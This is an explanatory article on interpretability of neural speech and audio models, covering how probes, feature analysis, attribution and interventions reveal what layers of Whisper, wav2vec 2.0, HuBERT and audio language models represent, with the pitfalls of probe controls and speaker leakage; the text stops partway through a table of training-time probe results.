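# Interpretability of audio models: what probing, feature analysis and attribution reveal about neural speech and sound representations

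## What is inside a neural audio model, and how can it be examined?

Interpretability research on audio models studies what neural networks for speech and other sounds compute internally, and how those computations lead to their outputs. Such networks transcribe meetings, recognise sirens and musical instruments, flag synthetic voices and answer spoken questions. Their designers know the architecture, but they do not know in advance what the activations (the numbers a trained network computes for a particular input) represent. Researchers therefore record activations while a network runs, test what information they carry, and sometimes change them to see whether the output changes. Similar work on text and images is further along. Lentz, Chrupała and colleagues (2025) wrote in their Interspeech conference tutorial, *Interpretability Techniques for Speech Models*, that speech technology had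 lagged behind both fields.

### From a spoken sentence to layers of vectors

*Estimating Surprisal from the Speech Signal* (Hopton, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings such as "Tom has been discussing the beads" to study the effort of listening. Suppose this sentence takes two seconds to say. A microphone follows the changing air pressure, and a computer stores its value at regular intervals, usually 16,000 times a second for speech models. The recording is then a list of 32,000 numbers, called the waveform. A single number means little on its own, since each depends heavily on its neighbours.

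Many models first convert the waveform into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy the sound has in each frequency band over time. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, introduced in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), is typical. Its software measures the energy in 80 bands over a window of 25 milliseconds (400 samples), then moves the window forward by 10 milliseconds and measures again. The bands follow the mel scale, which spaces frequencies roughly as human hearing does. Two seconds of speech give 200 columns of 80 numbers. Whisper always works on 30 seconds at a time, so its software fills the rest with silence, which makes the full input a grid of 80 by 3,000. *Au-M-ol* (2026), a report on a medical speech system with a Whisper encoder, gives the same dimensions.

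Two convolution layers then slide small learned filters along the time axis and halve the number of columns. From here on, the network holds one vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each 20-millisecond slice of audio, called a frame. The 30-second window has 1,500 frames, and the two-second sentence about the beads has 100. In the largest model of the original Whisper family, each vector has 1,280 numbers and passes through 32 layers, so the layer outputs alone contain about four million numbers for that sentence.

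wav2vec 2.0, developed at Facebook (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), uses seven convolution layers to process the waveform directly, without a spectrogram. Their combined step is 320 samples, so they again produce one vector per 20 milliseconds, and each vector draws on 25 milliseconds of sound. The smaller version of the model then passes vectors of 768 numbers through 12 further layers, while the larger version passes vectors of 1,024 numbers through 24.

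In both models these further layers are transformer layers, the design that text models also use. A transformer layer contains several attention heads. For each position in the sequence, a head computes a weight for every position it may draw on and copies in a mixture of their content according to those weights. The layer adds its results to the vector it receives rather than overwriting it, and researchers call this running sum, carried from layer to layer, the residual stream. After a few layers, the vector at a given frame describes more than its own 20 milliseconds and may hold information that attention brought in from the other end of the sentence.

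### Four kinds of model

A self-supervised speech model is an encoder, a network that turns sound into vectors. It learns from recordings without transcripts, using a training task derived from the audio itself. To train wav2vec 2.0, Baevski and colleagues hid about half of the frames, in stretches averaging 299 milliseconds. At each hidden position, the network had to distinguish the correct sound unit from 100 wrong ones taken from other hidden positions in the same recording. HuBERT instead predicts which cluster of similar sounds a hidden frame belongs to, and WavLM does the same on recordings with added noise or overlapping voices. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (Pasad, 2025) compares fifteen such encoders and related ones. None of the self-supervised encoders outputs text until someone adds an output layer and trains it on transcribed speech.

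Whisper is an encoder-decoder speech recogniser, a type of model that learns from audio paired with text. Its training data was 680,000 hours of such audio from the internet. The encoder produces the vectors described above. The decoder writes the transcript piece by piece, and at every step its attention heads draw on both the encoder's vectors and the text so far. Radford and colleagues call the decoder an audio-conditional language model. They also trained it on earlier parts of the transcript, hoping that context would resolve unclear audio. A word in a Whisper transcript can therefore come from the sound, from what usually follows the preceding words, or from both, and it is impossible to tell which from the transcript alone.

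Sound and music models identify what is audible rather than transcribing words. HTSAT, the encoder inside the small audio language model of *Mellow* (2025), takes ten seconds of audio and outputs the probability of each sound class in AudioSet, a large labelled collection, moment by moment and for the whole clip. It works at 32,000 samples a second. A recording can hold only frequencies below half its sampling rate, so the 16,000 samples a second that suffice for speech would lose the highest frequencies of a cymbal crash. Developers nevertheless use speech encoders for music too. *Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B* (2026) represents music with a Whisper encoder, whose output is averaged down to about one vector a second.

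An audio language model answers questions about sound in text, and some also answer in speech. It joins an audio encoder to a language model through a projector, a small network that converts the encoder's vectors to the size the language model uses for words. In the audio model from the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), for example, 17 encoder layers produce vectors of 512 numbers, and the projector turns each into a vector of 2,048 numbers, which the language model processes in the same way as a piece of text. Much interpretability work uses Qwen2-Audio, an open model with 8.2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Chu, Xu and colleagues built it from a Whisper encoder and the language model Qwen-7B (*Qwen2-Audio Technical Report*, 2024).

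Frames have grown longer in this last family. One vector covers 40 milliseconds in Qwen2-Audio, 80 in the LFM2 model and about 160 in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026). The encoder in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) also reaches 160 milliseconds, by describing each 40-millisecond slice with 20 codes from learned codebooks and then merging four slices into one vector. Longer frames save computation and do not necessarily reduce accuracy. In *Alignment Is All You Need* (2026), each of four encoders did best when the language model received between 6.25 and 12.5 vectors a second. But longer frames are harder to analyze. At 160 milliseconds, the sentence about the beads becomes a dozen or so vectors, and each may cover two or more speech sounds, which an explanation in terms of single vectors cannot separate.

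### Why sound is harder to explain than text

A language model receives text already divided into words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so an analyst can point to a word, delete it or replace it. Speech does not come divided into such units. *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (Mohamed, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes the speech signal as continuous, far longer than the matching text, and without obvious segments or a vocabulary. Speakers leave no gaps between most words, and "I scream" and "ice cream" can be the same string of sounds (Hopton and colleagues). Alignment software can mark where each word starts and stops if it has a transcript, but *Putting Natural in Natural Language Processing* (2023) described discovering words from sound alone as an unsolved research problem. A boundary that an analyst draws also need not correspond to anything in the network.

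Linguists divide speech into smaller units, including phones and phonemes. A phone is a speech sound as someone produces it, and a phoneme is a category of sounds that distinguishes words in a particular language. The p in "pin" comes with a puff of air that the p in "spin" lacks, so these are two phones, but they belong to one phoneme because no two English words differ by the puff alone. Even these units have no fixed acoustic shape. The same phoneme has an unlimited number of possible versions, because its sound varies with the surrounding sounds, the speaker's vocal tract, the microphone and the room's echo.

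A voice also carries more than words. Prosody is the pitch, timing, loudness and stress of speech, and it can turn "you're leaving" from a statement into a question. The survey *Summarizing Speech* (2025) points out that transcripts often lose it. Paralinguistic information is what a voice conveys beyond the words, such as emotion, speaking style, age or accent. One waveform mixes all of this with background noise and perhaps a second speaker. Different tasks need different parts of the mixture. Mohamed and colleagues observe that a speech recogniser should ignore who is talking, while a speaker recogniser should ignore what the person says.

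The mixture of information in audio makes it difficult to change one property at a time. Swapping "he" for "she" in a text leaves the other words unchanged, but raising the pitch of a recording may change the speaker's apparent gender, age and mood all at once, and the editing may leave traces that a network detects. Audio is also redundant. If an experimenter removes one frame, its neighbours still hold nearly the same information, so the output may hardly change even when that stretch of sound was important. The network can also respond to the silence left in its place.

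### Four questions and the methods that answer them

A probe is a simple predictor that researchers train to recover a property, such as the phone in a frame or the speaker's accent, from the activations of one layer in a frozen model, whose parameters no longer change. Probes are usually linear, computing Wh + b from an activation vector h, with the weights W and offsets b learned in training. For a property of a whole recording, researchers commonly average the vectors over time first. If the probe does well on recordings it was not trained on, the property is decodable from that layer. A good score is hard to interpret without controls, because a powerful probe can learn the task from its training examples with little help from the model's representations.

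The obvious unit of a representation is the neuron, one number in the vector, but *AR&D* (Faisal, Ta and colleagues, 2026) reports that single neurons in audio language models frequently respond to several unrelated concepts. Feature analysis looks for better units, mainly with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers hope it stands for one thing, such as laughter or a particular vowel. *AudioSAE* (2026) applies the method to Whisper and HuBERT. Unlike a probe, which requires someone to name the property beforehand, a sparse autoencoder can find properties nobody thought to look for, but researchers must then work out what each feature means.

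Attribution methods give each part of the input a score that estimates its contribution to one output. Some compute the gradient, which measures how strongly the output would react to a tiny change in each part. Others mask or alter parts and run the model again. In text the parts are words, but for audio researchers must choose among samples, spectrogram cells, frames, phones and words. *Post-hoc Disentanglement of Textual and Acoustic Features in Pre-trained Speech Encoders* (2024) treats choosing informative units as a central difficulty in applying these methods to speech. The choice also limits what the scores can show. A frame's score indicates when something important happened, but not whether it was the word or the tone of voice.

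Interventions modify a model's activations while it runs to test what changes as a result. Researchers can set a component to zero, push an activation along a chosen direction (steering), or copy in activations from a run on a different recording (patching). In *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, Chen, Huang and Lee (2026) distinguish such interventions from observational methods, which leave the computation unchanged and so reveal only correlations. They say interpretability work on speech and audio still relies heavily on observation. Attribution by masking does not fit neatly into either category because it alters the input, so it cannot show which internal activations carried the effect.

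### Decodable is not the same as used

A speaker's gender is easy to read from Whisper's activations, even though the model's task is to output words and a transcript is normally the same whether a man or a woman reads the sentence. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, trained linear probes on 2,000 audiobook recordings and tested them on 500 others. The probe at layer 25 of Whisper's 32 encoder layers classified the recorded gender correctly 94.6% of the time.

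The probe's high accuracy has two possible explanations, and the score alone can't distinguish between them. The recogniser may have no use for pitch and vocal resonance but pass them along because they are in the sound. Or it may depend on them, since the same vowel has different resonances in different voices, and some estimate of the voice would help identify the vowel.

To tell these apart, one has to remove the information. Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, did this with speech recognisers based on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. After each layer, they shifted the activations so that the averages for male and female speakers were the same, after which no linear probe can separate the two groups. They then measured the word error rate, which is the number of inserted, deleted and substituted words divided by the number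 spoken. On audiobook speech, it rose from 2.76% to 2.77% for wav2vec 2.0 and from 2.07% to 2.90% for HuBERT.

The wav2vec 2.0 figure is a clear example of a property that is decodable but not needed, at least in the form a linear probe can detect. The HuBERT result is less clear. Krishnan and colleagues describe the overall effect of erasure as minimal, but the error rate of 2.90% is about 40% higher than before, and the measurement cannot show whether the recogniser relied on gender or on something else that the erasure also damaged. Even in wav2vec 2.0, the early layers rebuilt the gender information almost completely from what remained after erasure, so later computations in those layers may still have had access to it.

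## How does a probe work on sound, and when does its score mean something?

A probe's score, such as the 94.6% for speaker gender in Whisper, depends on the choice of labels, frames, test recordings and form of probe as well as on the model. At least one of these choices can change a score by more than twenty points even when the model stays the same.

### From a labelled recording to a score

Suppose the property is the phone. The researcher runs a recording through the frozen model and stores every layer's vectors. TIMIT, an old collection of read English sentences, comes with phone labels whose boundaries are exact to the individual audio sample. To label larger collections, researchers use alignment software, which looks up the pronunciation of each transcribed word and finds the start and end times that best fit the sound. If the software places the vowel of "beads" between 1.60 and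 1.72 seconds, a model with 20-millisecond frames has six vectors for that vowel, numbers 81 to 86, and each gets the vowel's label.

The next step is to choose a vector for the probe. Frames at the edge of a phone already contain some of the neighbouring sound, because the tongue and lips start moving early. *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (Pasad, Chou and Livescu, 2021) therefore averages only the central third of each phone, which here would be frames 83 and 84. For words, it averages all the frames. *Similarity Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (2020) classifies speakers from the mean over an utterance. Averaging discards order, so a probe on the mean vector can detect that a sound occurred, but not when.

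In a phone probe, the linear map Wh + b gives one number per phone, and softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. With 39 phones and vectors of 768 numbers, W has 29,952 weights and b has 39 offsets. For a continuous property such as pitch, the probe outputs a single predicted value, and its score is R², the share of the property's variation that the predictions account for.

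Researchers then repeat the procedure for every layer. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) covers 49 sets of vectors in Gemma-4-12B, a model that takes in audio without a separate encoder. The test recordings should come from speakers who are not in the probe's training data. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) used questions and statements from 72 speakers. For each layer, they trained 72 probes, tested each on the one speaker left out of its training data, and averaged the results.

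### Comparing representations without a classifier

Pasad, Chou and Livescu wanted to avoid classifiers, because the results depend on how one designs and trains them. They used canonical correlation analysis, which suits properties that are themselves vectors. Say each frame has a layer vector of 768 numbers and a spectrogram column of 80. The method looks for one weighted sum of the 768 numbers and one weighted sum of the 80 that correlate as strongly as possible across all frames:

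(v₁, w₁) = argmax corr(vᵀX, wᵀY)

It then finds a second pair of weighted sums, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until there are as many pairs as the shorter vector has entries. The score is an average of these correlations, with a maximum of 1. Pasad and colleagues used a variant that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the input and is less prone to spurious correlations. The method still fits weights to data, so it needs many examples (they used about 150,000 frames for this comparison), and like a linear probe it misses nonlinear relationships.

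Representational similarity analysis, which comes from neuroscience, fits no weights in its basic form. For each pair of recordings, it measures how similar the model's vectors are, usually from the angle between them, and how similar the phoneme strings are. A common string measure divides the number of edits needed to turn one string into the other by the length of the longer string, then subtracts the result from 1. "Pin" and "spin" differ by one insertion, and "spin" has four phonemes, so their similarity is 0.75. If the two kinds of similarity correlate across many pairs, recordings with similar phonemes tend to have similar vectors.

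Comparing vectors by the angle between them has a weakness, because every dimension contributes to that angle. Huo and Dunbar (2026) point out in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* that a layer may represent a property very accurately in a few dimensions while irrelevant dimensions mask it. A linear probe could still find the property. Other measures need no target property. For example, Sadok and Alameda-Pineda (2026) use entropy in *INSIDESSL* to estimate how many dimensions a layer's vectors spread over. However, these measures describe the shape of a representation, not its content.

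### Untrained networks also score well

A probe can often do well on a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing about speech, because the network's layers still pass on a scrambled version of the sound and the probe can undo enough of the scrambling. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, measured the size of this effect. They tested trained and random versions of a transformer speech recogniser and two recurrent networks, one that transcribed speech and one that matched photographs with spoken captions. Recurrent networks process sound step by step and carry a running state along.

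They ran both a probe and representational similarity analysis on all of them, once on single frames and once on vectors pooled over the whole utterance. The single-frame probe predicted the phoneme at that moment, while the pooled probe predicted which phonemes occurred anywhere in the utterance.

Both methods clearly separated trained from random networks with pooled vectors, but often failed to with single frames. On single frames, the similarity analysis found only weak correlations in any network, and the probe's scores for the trained and random versions of the caption-matching network were close at every layer. The probe did separate the two versions of the transformer. Chrupała and colleagues attribute this difference to architecture. A random recurrent network blends each frame with its neighbours, which gives the probe useful context before any learning, whereas a random transformer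 blends all positions at once.

They recommend always running the untrained network as a baseline and using pooled vectors alongside single frames. The case for pooling is a little weaker than the clear separation between trained and random networks suggests. In the random recurrent networks, vectors averaged over time are close to zero, so part of the gap comes from the averaging rather than from training.

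Comparing a probe's score with the score from an untrained model can change the conclusion. Peng and Nuchged probed the projector output of Phi-4-multimodal, an audio language model, for four acted emotions, where guessing would give 25%. On one collection of recordings, the probe reached 54% on the trained model but 60% on the same architecture with random parameters, so the 54% is not evidence that the model learned emotion information. For Qwen2.5-Omni on the same collection, the probe reached 88% with trained parameters and 60% with random ones, which is evidence that this model did learn it.

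Even a gain over a random network may have mixed causes. Martin, Gauthier and colleagues (2023), in *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information*, studied distinctions such as whether a "p" comes with a puff of air, as in "pin". They traced the probes' success partly to training on speech and partly to the large number of dimensions in the representations. A network trained on sounds other than speech is a stricter baseline. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) uses a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on non-speech recordings of acoustic scenes. Its probe reconstructs which words in a sentence depend grammatically on which, and the result is also compared with a trivial structure that links each word to its neighbours. The speech-trained models' reconstructions eventually came closer to the true grammar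 than to the trivial structure, while the acoustic-scene model's were closer to the trivial structure.

### When the probe learns the task itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn from its training examples alone. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, a text model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer. The hidden layer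 added only 0.1 points on the real task but 21.6 on the control, which is a good reason to prefer the linear probe.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because the control task removes ambiguity from language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it one label, so the best solution is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control scores dropped substantially when the same probes ran on a random network. The control score therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe. A probe has to recognise a word before it can recall its label, so low selectivity may only mean that words are easy to identify in that layer.

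A simpler check is to repeat the task with a linear probe, as *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026) does for phonemes alongside its probe with 256 hidden units. Another is to shuffle the labels at random across recordings, which leaves the probe nothing to learn, not even a regular assignment of labels to memorise. The score on new recordings should then fall to chance. If it doesn't, something has leaked from the training set into the test set.

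### The same voice in training and test

In audio, the most common source of leakage between training and test data is speaker identity. A person's diagnosis, accent or age is the same in all their recordings, so a probe can predict the label by recognising a voice from the training data.

Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured the effect of having the same speakers in the training and test sets. They used clinical interviews of 189 people, 56 of whom had questionnaire scores that indicated depression. The test set was 714 segments of speech from 38 people. They built two training sets of 5,117 segments each. One contained no speech from those 38 people, and the other included 714 different segments from them. A linear classifier on a frozen wav2vec 2.0 was right 54.06% of the time without the overlap and 76.75% with it. When they also trained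 the encoder, accuracy was 58.74% without the overlap and 97.65% with it.

With two possible answers, 54% is little better than chance, so most of the apparent success in the overlapping condition did not come from signs of depression that carry over to new people. Some of it may have come from the recording conditions rather than the voice, because each participant gave only one interview and the segments from it probably shared a room and microphone. Splitting the data by speaker removes both problems, but it doesn't work for a probe for speaker identity, which can only name people it has heard in training.

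### How much of the information a probe can use

Accuracy is a poor measure of information. If a property has two equally frequent values, such as question and statement, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about it before any sound is heard. A probe that is right 60% of the time, and assigns each of its answers a probability of 0.6, removes only 0.03 bits of that uncertainty. With probabilities that likewise match its accuracy, a probe removes 0.28 bits at 80% and 0.53 bits at 90%. Going from 80% to 90% therefore removes about nine times as much uncertainty as going from 50% to 60%.

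Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity for this purpose, V-information. V is a set of permitted predictors, for instance all linear probes. Each predictor f receives the activation x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to the true label y, at a cost of −log₂ f[x](y) bits. The cost is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and 0.15 bits at 0.9. The remaining uncertainty is the average cost for the best predictor in the set,

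H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y),

and the usable information is the reduction from what the best predictor achieves without x:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

The restriction to V matters because classical mutual information ignores how hard the information is to extract. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages, which in the classical theory contain everything about the sender's plans, since unlimited computation could decrypt them. The classical theory also implies that no layer of a speech model can contain more information about the words than the waveform does, because the model computes every layer from the waveform. While classical mutual information can only stay level or fall from layer to layer, V-information can rise when the network puts the words into a form that a simple predictor can read, which is what we want to detect.

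Peng and Nuchged report both kinds of score for the language-model layers of their audio models. They first used AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. For telling questions from statements, the AUC was 0.81 to 0.83. A linear probe on the same activations recovered only 0.23 to 0.41 bits out of a possible 1, with wide margins of error. The strongest emotion results were 1.49 to 1.75 out of 2 bits, and shuffled labels gave about zero. The two figures for questions are compatible because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and Peng and Nuchged computed it with the model's own output weights, not the probe. But anyone who saw only the AUC would think the models represent intonation better than the bits suggest.

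A related measure, description length, is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits for the probe or for the examples it needs. Voita and Titov (2020) use it in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* because accuracy often barely differs between pretrained and random networks, or between real and random labels. All these measures depend on the chosen probe, and a stronger one may extract more.

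### Properties that occur together

Anyone who knows the phonemes of a word can usually name the word. A probe that identifies words may therefore be detecting phonemes, and its score alone is not enough to tell. Huo and Dunbar tested this in HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. They fitted a regression that predicts each activation from its phoneme label (roughly, the average activation for that phoneme) and subtracted the prediction from the activation. At HuBERT's ninth layer, the score of a linear phoneme probe then fell from 86% to 28%. Word recognition had peaked at that layer, at somewhat more than 90%, and much of it remained even after they removed information about sequences of three phonemes.

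The evidence for a separate representation of words is good but incomplete. The most common phoneme makes up 11.6% of the frames, so the phoneme probe's score of 28% shows that some phoneme information was still present. Huo and Dunbar argue that the word and phoneme probes must draw on different information, because their scores changed differently across the layers. They also acknowledge that the model might combine longer stretches of sound without storing anything about the word itself.

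Conditional probing handles correlated properties without subtracting anything. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on a baseline B and another on B joined with the activation. The difference estimates what the activation adds:

I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h)

Ordinary probes of the text model RoBERTa had suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Hewitt and colleagues used the word itself as the baseline and found that only the information already obvious from the word fades, while information the model derived from context remains.

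Sharon, Hacioglu and Stolcke (2026), in *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know*, applied the same idea in the opposite direction. They predicted when a telephone speaker finishes a turn, and measured how much 41 prosodic features add to a speech recogniser's activations. The features added 0.053 bits per frame at the raw spectrogram input and 0.018 at the encoder's final layer. They found the same drop when they replaced the linear detector with a small neural network, so the linear detector's limited capacity does not explain it.

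Most of the 0.018 bits reflected who was speaking, and only 0.004 came from timing. Sharon and colleagues tested this by shifting the prosodic measurements in time within each utterance, which preserved the speaker's typical pitch but meant the measurements no longer lined up with the end of the turn. The shifted measurements still gave about 0.014 bits, even though no speaker was in both the training and test data. People with higher voices may on average take turns differently, and a probe can learn that from one group of speakers and apply it to another. Splitting the data by speaker prevents a probe from recalling individuals, but not from using such group differences.

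### Turning the probe around

*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) starts with two scores for wav2vec 2.0. At the best layer for each task, a linear probe identified speakers with 94.5% accuracy and phones with 70.3%, both averaged so that each class counts equally. The tasks differ in number of classes, chance level and difficulty, so the higher score for speakers doesn't show that the model represents them more strongly than phones. A high score shows only that the information is available, not how much of the representation it accounts for.

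Shen and colleagues' encoding probe works in the other direction, predicting the activations from the properties. For each frame, they assembled five blocks of information: acoustic measurements such as pitch and resonances, the probability of each phone, the speaker's identity, the word's grammatical role, and a text model's vector for the word. They fitted a linear regression to reconstruct wav2vec 2.0's activations from all five blocks, using about 230,000 frames of audiobook speech. They measured error as unexplained variance (1 − R²), the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction misses. They then left out one block, refitted the regression and recorded how much the unexplained variance rose. Because the other blocks stay in, the rise reflects only what the missing block contributes beyond them.

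An invented example shows how the two directions can differ. Suppose there are two equally frequent speakers and four equally frequent phones, with speaker and phone independent of each other, and an activation consists of two numbers. The first is −1 for one speaker and +1 for the other, with no noise, so its variance is 1. The second averages −6, −2, 2 or 6 depending on the phone, which gives a variance of 20, and normally distributed noise adds 9 to that. The total variance is 30.

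| Left out of the encoding probe | Unexplained variance | Rise | Accuracy of an ordinary probe for the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9/30 = 0.30 | – | – |
| Speaker | 10/30 = 0.33 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Phone | 29/30 = 0.97 | 0.67 | 62% |

A probe can decode the speaker perfectly because nothing else affects the first number. The phone is harder to decode, even though it accounts for two thirds of the variation and the speaker for a thirtieth.

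The actual results for wav2vec 2.0 show the same pattern, though less extremely. At every layer of the original model and of a version trained further to transcribe speech, removing the acoustic or the phonetic block raised the unexplained variance more than removing the speaker block did. Training for transcription further reduced the speaker block's contribution. In a version trained to identify speakers, the upper layers represented almost nothing but the speaker. Removing the speaker block left nearly all the variance in those layers unexplained, while removing the acoustic or the phonetic block made hardly any difference. Yet an ordinary probe could still decode phones from those layers well above chance.

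Syntactic features explained some variance that lexical features did not. Leaving out the syntactic block raised the unexplained variance even when the lexical block was still included, though leaving out the lexical block had a larger effect. Both effects were larger in the text model BERT than in the speech models, and transcription training increased both in wav2vec 2.0.

Comparisons between blocks need caution because a block can explain more simply by having more dimensions, and the lexical block has 100 while the acoustic block has 25. When Shen and colleagues compressed the lexical block to 25 dimensions, it kept only about 57% of its contribution. They therefore trust comparisons of the same block across models more, such as the drop in the speaker block's contribution after transcription training. Shuffling a block's values instead of removing the block gave nearly the same curves,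 so having fewer inputs does not explain the results. If two blocks carry the same information, removing either one changes little, and their shared contribution shows up only when both are removed.

### Why neither direction shows use

The encoding probe is better than the ordinary probe at measuring how much of a representation a property accounts for, but Shen and colleagues state that it is observational and can't establish what role the property has in the model's computation. The same limit applies to canonical correlation, similarity analysis and every control described above. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) therefore treats its probe scores as a measure of access and makes no causal claim about transcription.

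Suppose that, in the invented example, the next layer multiplies the second number by zero and passes on only the first. The phone now has no effect on the output, although it accounts for two thirds of the variance, and the speaker, which accounts for only a thirtieth, determines it entirely. The figures in the table stay the same, because researchers compute them from one layer's activations and a list of labels, without looking at whether later layers use the information or discard it.

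## What do speech models represent, and at which layers?

Repeating one measurement at every layer of a model gives a profile, a curve that shows where a property is easiest to decode. The labels, the recordings and the form of the probe stay the same across layers, so the rises and falls must come from the activations. Profiles of the best-known speech models differ considerably, mostly because the models learned to predict different things.

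### The first profiles

In 2021, Pasad and colleagues measured what each layer of wav2vec 2.0 represents. Its convolution layers receive the raw waveform, but their output correlated strongly with a spectrogram, so the network had learned to compute something close to one. In the 12-layer version, information about phones peaked around layers 6 and 7, and information about word identity followed almost the same curve. To look for meaning, they compared the activations for each word with its GloVe vector, a list of numbers computed from the words that appear near it in written text. This similarity peaked in layers 7 and 8. In later layers, the activations became more like the output of the convolution layers again.

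The stages are easier to tell apart in the 24-layer version trained on 60,000 hours of speech. Word identity was about equally strong in layers 12 to 18, and similarity to GloVe peaked in layers 14 to 16. Phonetic information peaked at layer 11, dipped, and peaked again at layers 18 and 19. The same architecture trained on 960 hours had no such dip, which suggests that the amount of training data caused it rather than the number of layers.

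A low score in a late layer doesn't prove that the network has discarded the property, because each vector in these comparisons covers only a single frame, phone or word. Attention can raise the score by bringing in information about that unit from the rest of the recording, or lower it by spreading the information over other frames.

Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022), in *Comparative Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, compared eleven models. wav2vec 2.0 and its multilingual version, XLSR-53, lost phonetic and word information in their highest layers, while HuBERT and WavLM retained high levels of both there. In a network with random parameters, the activations hardly changed from layer to layer, so the differences between layers in the trained models come from training.

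Pasad and colleagues also ranked the layers by their correlation with word labels, and the ranking closely matched how well each layer worked for tasks such as recognising speech and classifying spoken commands (the average rank correlation was 0.90). However, speech recognisers built on layers 22 and 24 of the larger wav2vec 2.0 failed to train properly, although those layers had a fairly high phone score of 0.6.

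### Why the training target matters

wav2vec 2.0 learns to pick out the correct sound unit for each hidden frame, and that unit comes from the convolution layers, which cover about 25 milliseconds of sound. The last layers must therefore supply local acoustic detail. Knowing the phoneme or the word helps the network to get there, but it isn't the answer that training rewards.

HuBERT is trained in two rounds. In the first, the network predicts clusters of mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a compact description of the spectrum in each frame. Researchers then cluster the activations of that network's sixth layer and train a new network from scratch to predict these clusters. The sixth-layer activations already reflect speech sounds more than raw acoustics, so training on their clusters favors keeping phonetic information through the second network's last layers. WavLM is also trained to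 predict clusters of HuBERT's activations.

The two models also differ in their training objective, which is another possible explanation. wav2vec 2.0 is trained to distinguish the right answer from a sample of wrong ones (a contrastive objective), whereas HuBERT is trained to predict the right cluster out of all the clusters. Huo and Dunbar (2025) separated the two factors in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*. They built a version of HuBERT that differed only in using the contrastive objective, and trained it and the original for two rounds of 250,000 updates each.

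The training round made more difference than the training objective. With either objective, the correlation with word identity in first-round networks peaked at about 0.60 in layers 6 and 7 and fell almost to its starting level by the final layer. In second-round networks, it peaked at about 0.66 in layer 9 and fell far less. The correlation with speaker identity was highest in the final layers after the first round, but dropped in those layers after the second.

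Second-round networks indirectly benefit from twice as much training, so Huo and Dunbar also trained wav2vec 2.0 for 500,000 updates, but its profile still looked like that of a first-round network. A third round of HuBERT training raised the correlation with words again and left the correlation with phonemes about the same. These experiments used small models and English audiobooks, with one speaker per training example. They are still better evidence than a comparison of published models, which differ in several ways at once.

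Some newer models learn from soft targets, which give each frame a probability for every cluster instead of a single label. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster Assignments in Soft Targets Shape Speech Representations*, kept the most likely cluster and all the probability values but shuffled the remaining values among the other clusters. They trained S-JEPA three times on the true targets and three times on the shuffled ones. In all three comparisons, a linear probe identified phones more accurately in the model trained on true targets, by 1.55, 0.12 and 1.07 percentage points. However, one gain is close to zero, and the models learned from only 20 hours of speech.

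### What a model learns early and what it learns late

*Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* examines when properties become decodable during training, which a finished model can't show. A team in Nara trained HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 from scratch on 960 hours of English speech, saved checkpoints starting after 100 updates, and trained a probe on every layer of every checkpoint.

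Most of the scores are F1 values, which combine the share of the probe's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects. F1 reaches 1 only if both are perfect. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the classes, so rare phonemes count as much as common ones.

| Property | Measure | After 100 updates | HuBERT, final | wav2vec 2.0, final | Best layer, final (HuBERT / wav2vec 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
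| Pitch in hertz | R² | about 0.82 by 10,000 updates | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1 / 1 |
| Phone boundaries | F1 | 0.65 to 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 4 / 1 |
| Pitch, high or low for the speaker | F1 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 7 / 5 |
| Position of word stress | Macro-F1 | 0.58 to 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 7 / 8 |
| Phoneme identity (38 classes) | Macro-F1 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 9 / 8 |

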